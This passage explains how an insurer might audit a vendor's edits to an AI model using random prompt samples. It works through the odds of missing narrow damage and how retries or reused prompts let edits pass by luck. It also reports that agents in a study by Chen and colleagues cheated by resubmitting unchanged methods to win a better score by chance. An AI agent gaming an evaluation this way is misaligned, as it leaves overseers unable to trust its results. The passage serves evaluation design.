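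Random requests are also a poor way to find damage confined to one subject. If an edit ruins every answer about flood cover, and flood cover makes up 0.1 per cent of requests, a sample of 149 has only a 14 per cent chance of including a request about it. Observation can help, because the vendor can list the texts on which the edited feature or neuron is most active, and the insurer can write extra prompts on those subjects. For the "cat" feature, the list might have included texts about catalytic converters.

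The insurer should also limit how often the vendor can retry. An edit that spoils 2 per cent of requests has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 149-request test by luck. If the vendor submits 20 such edits, each tested on a new random sample, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by luck. If the insurer reused the same prompts instead, the vendor could adjust the edit until it passed them. The insurer could let the vendor practise on one set of prompts and keep another for a single final attempt.
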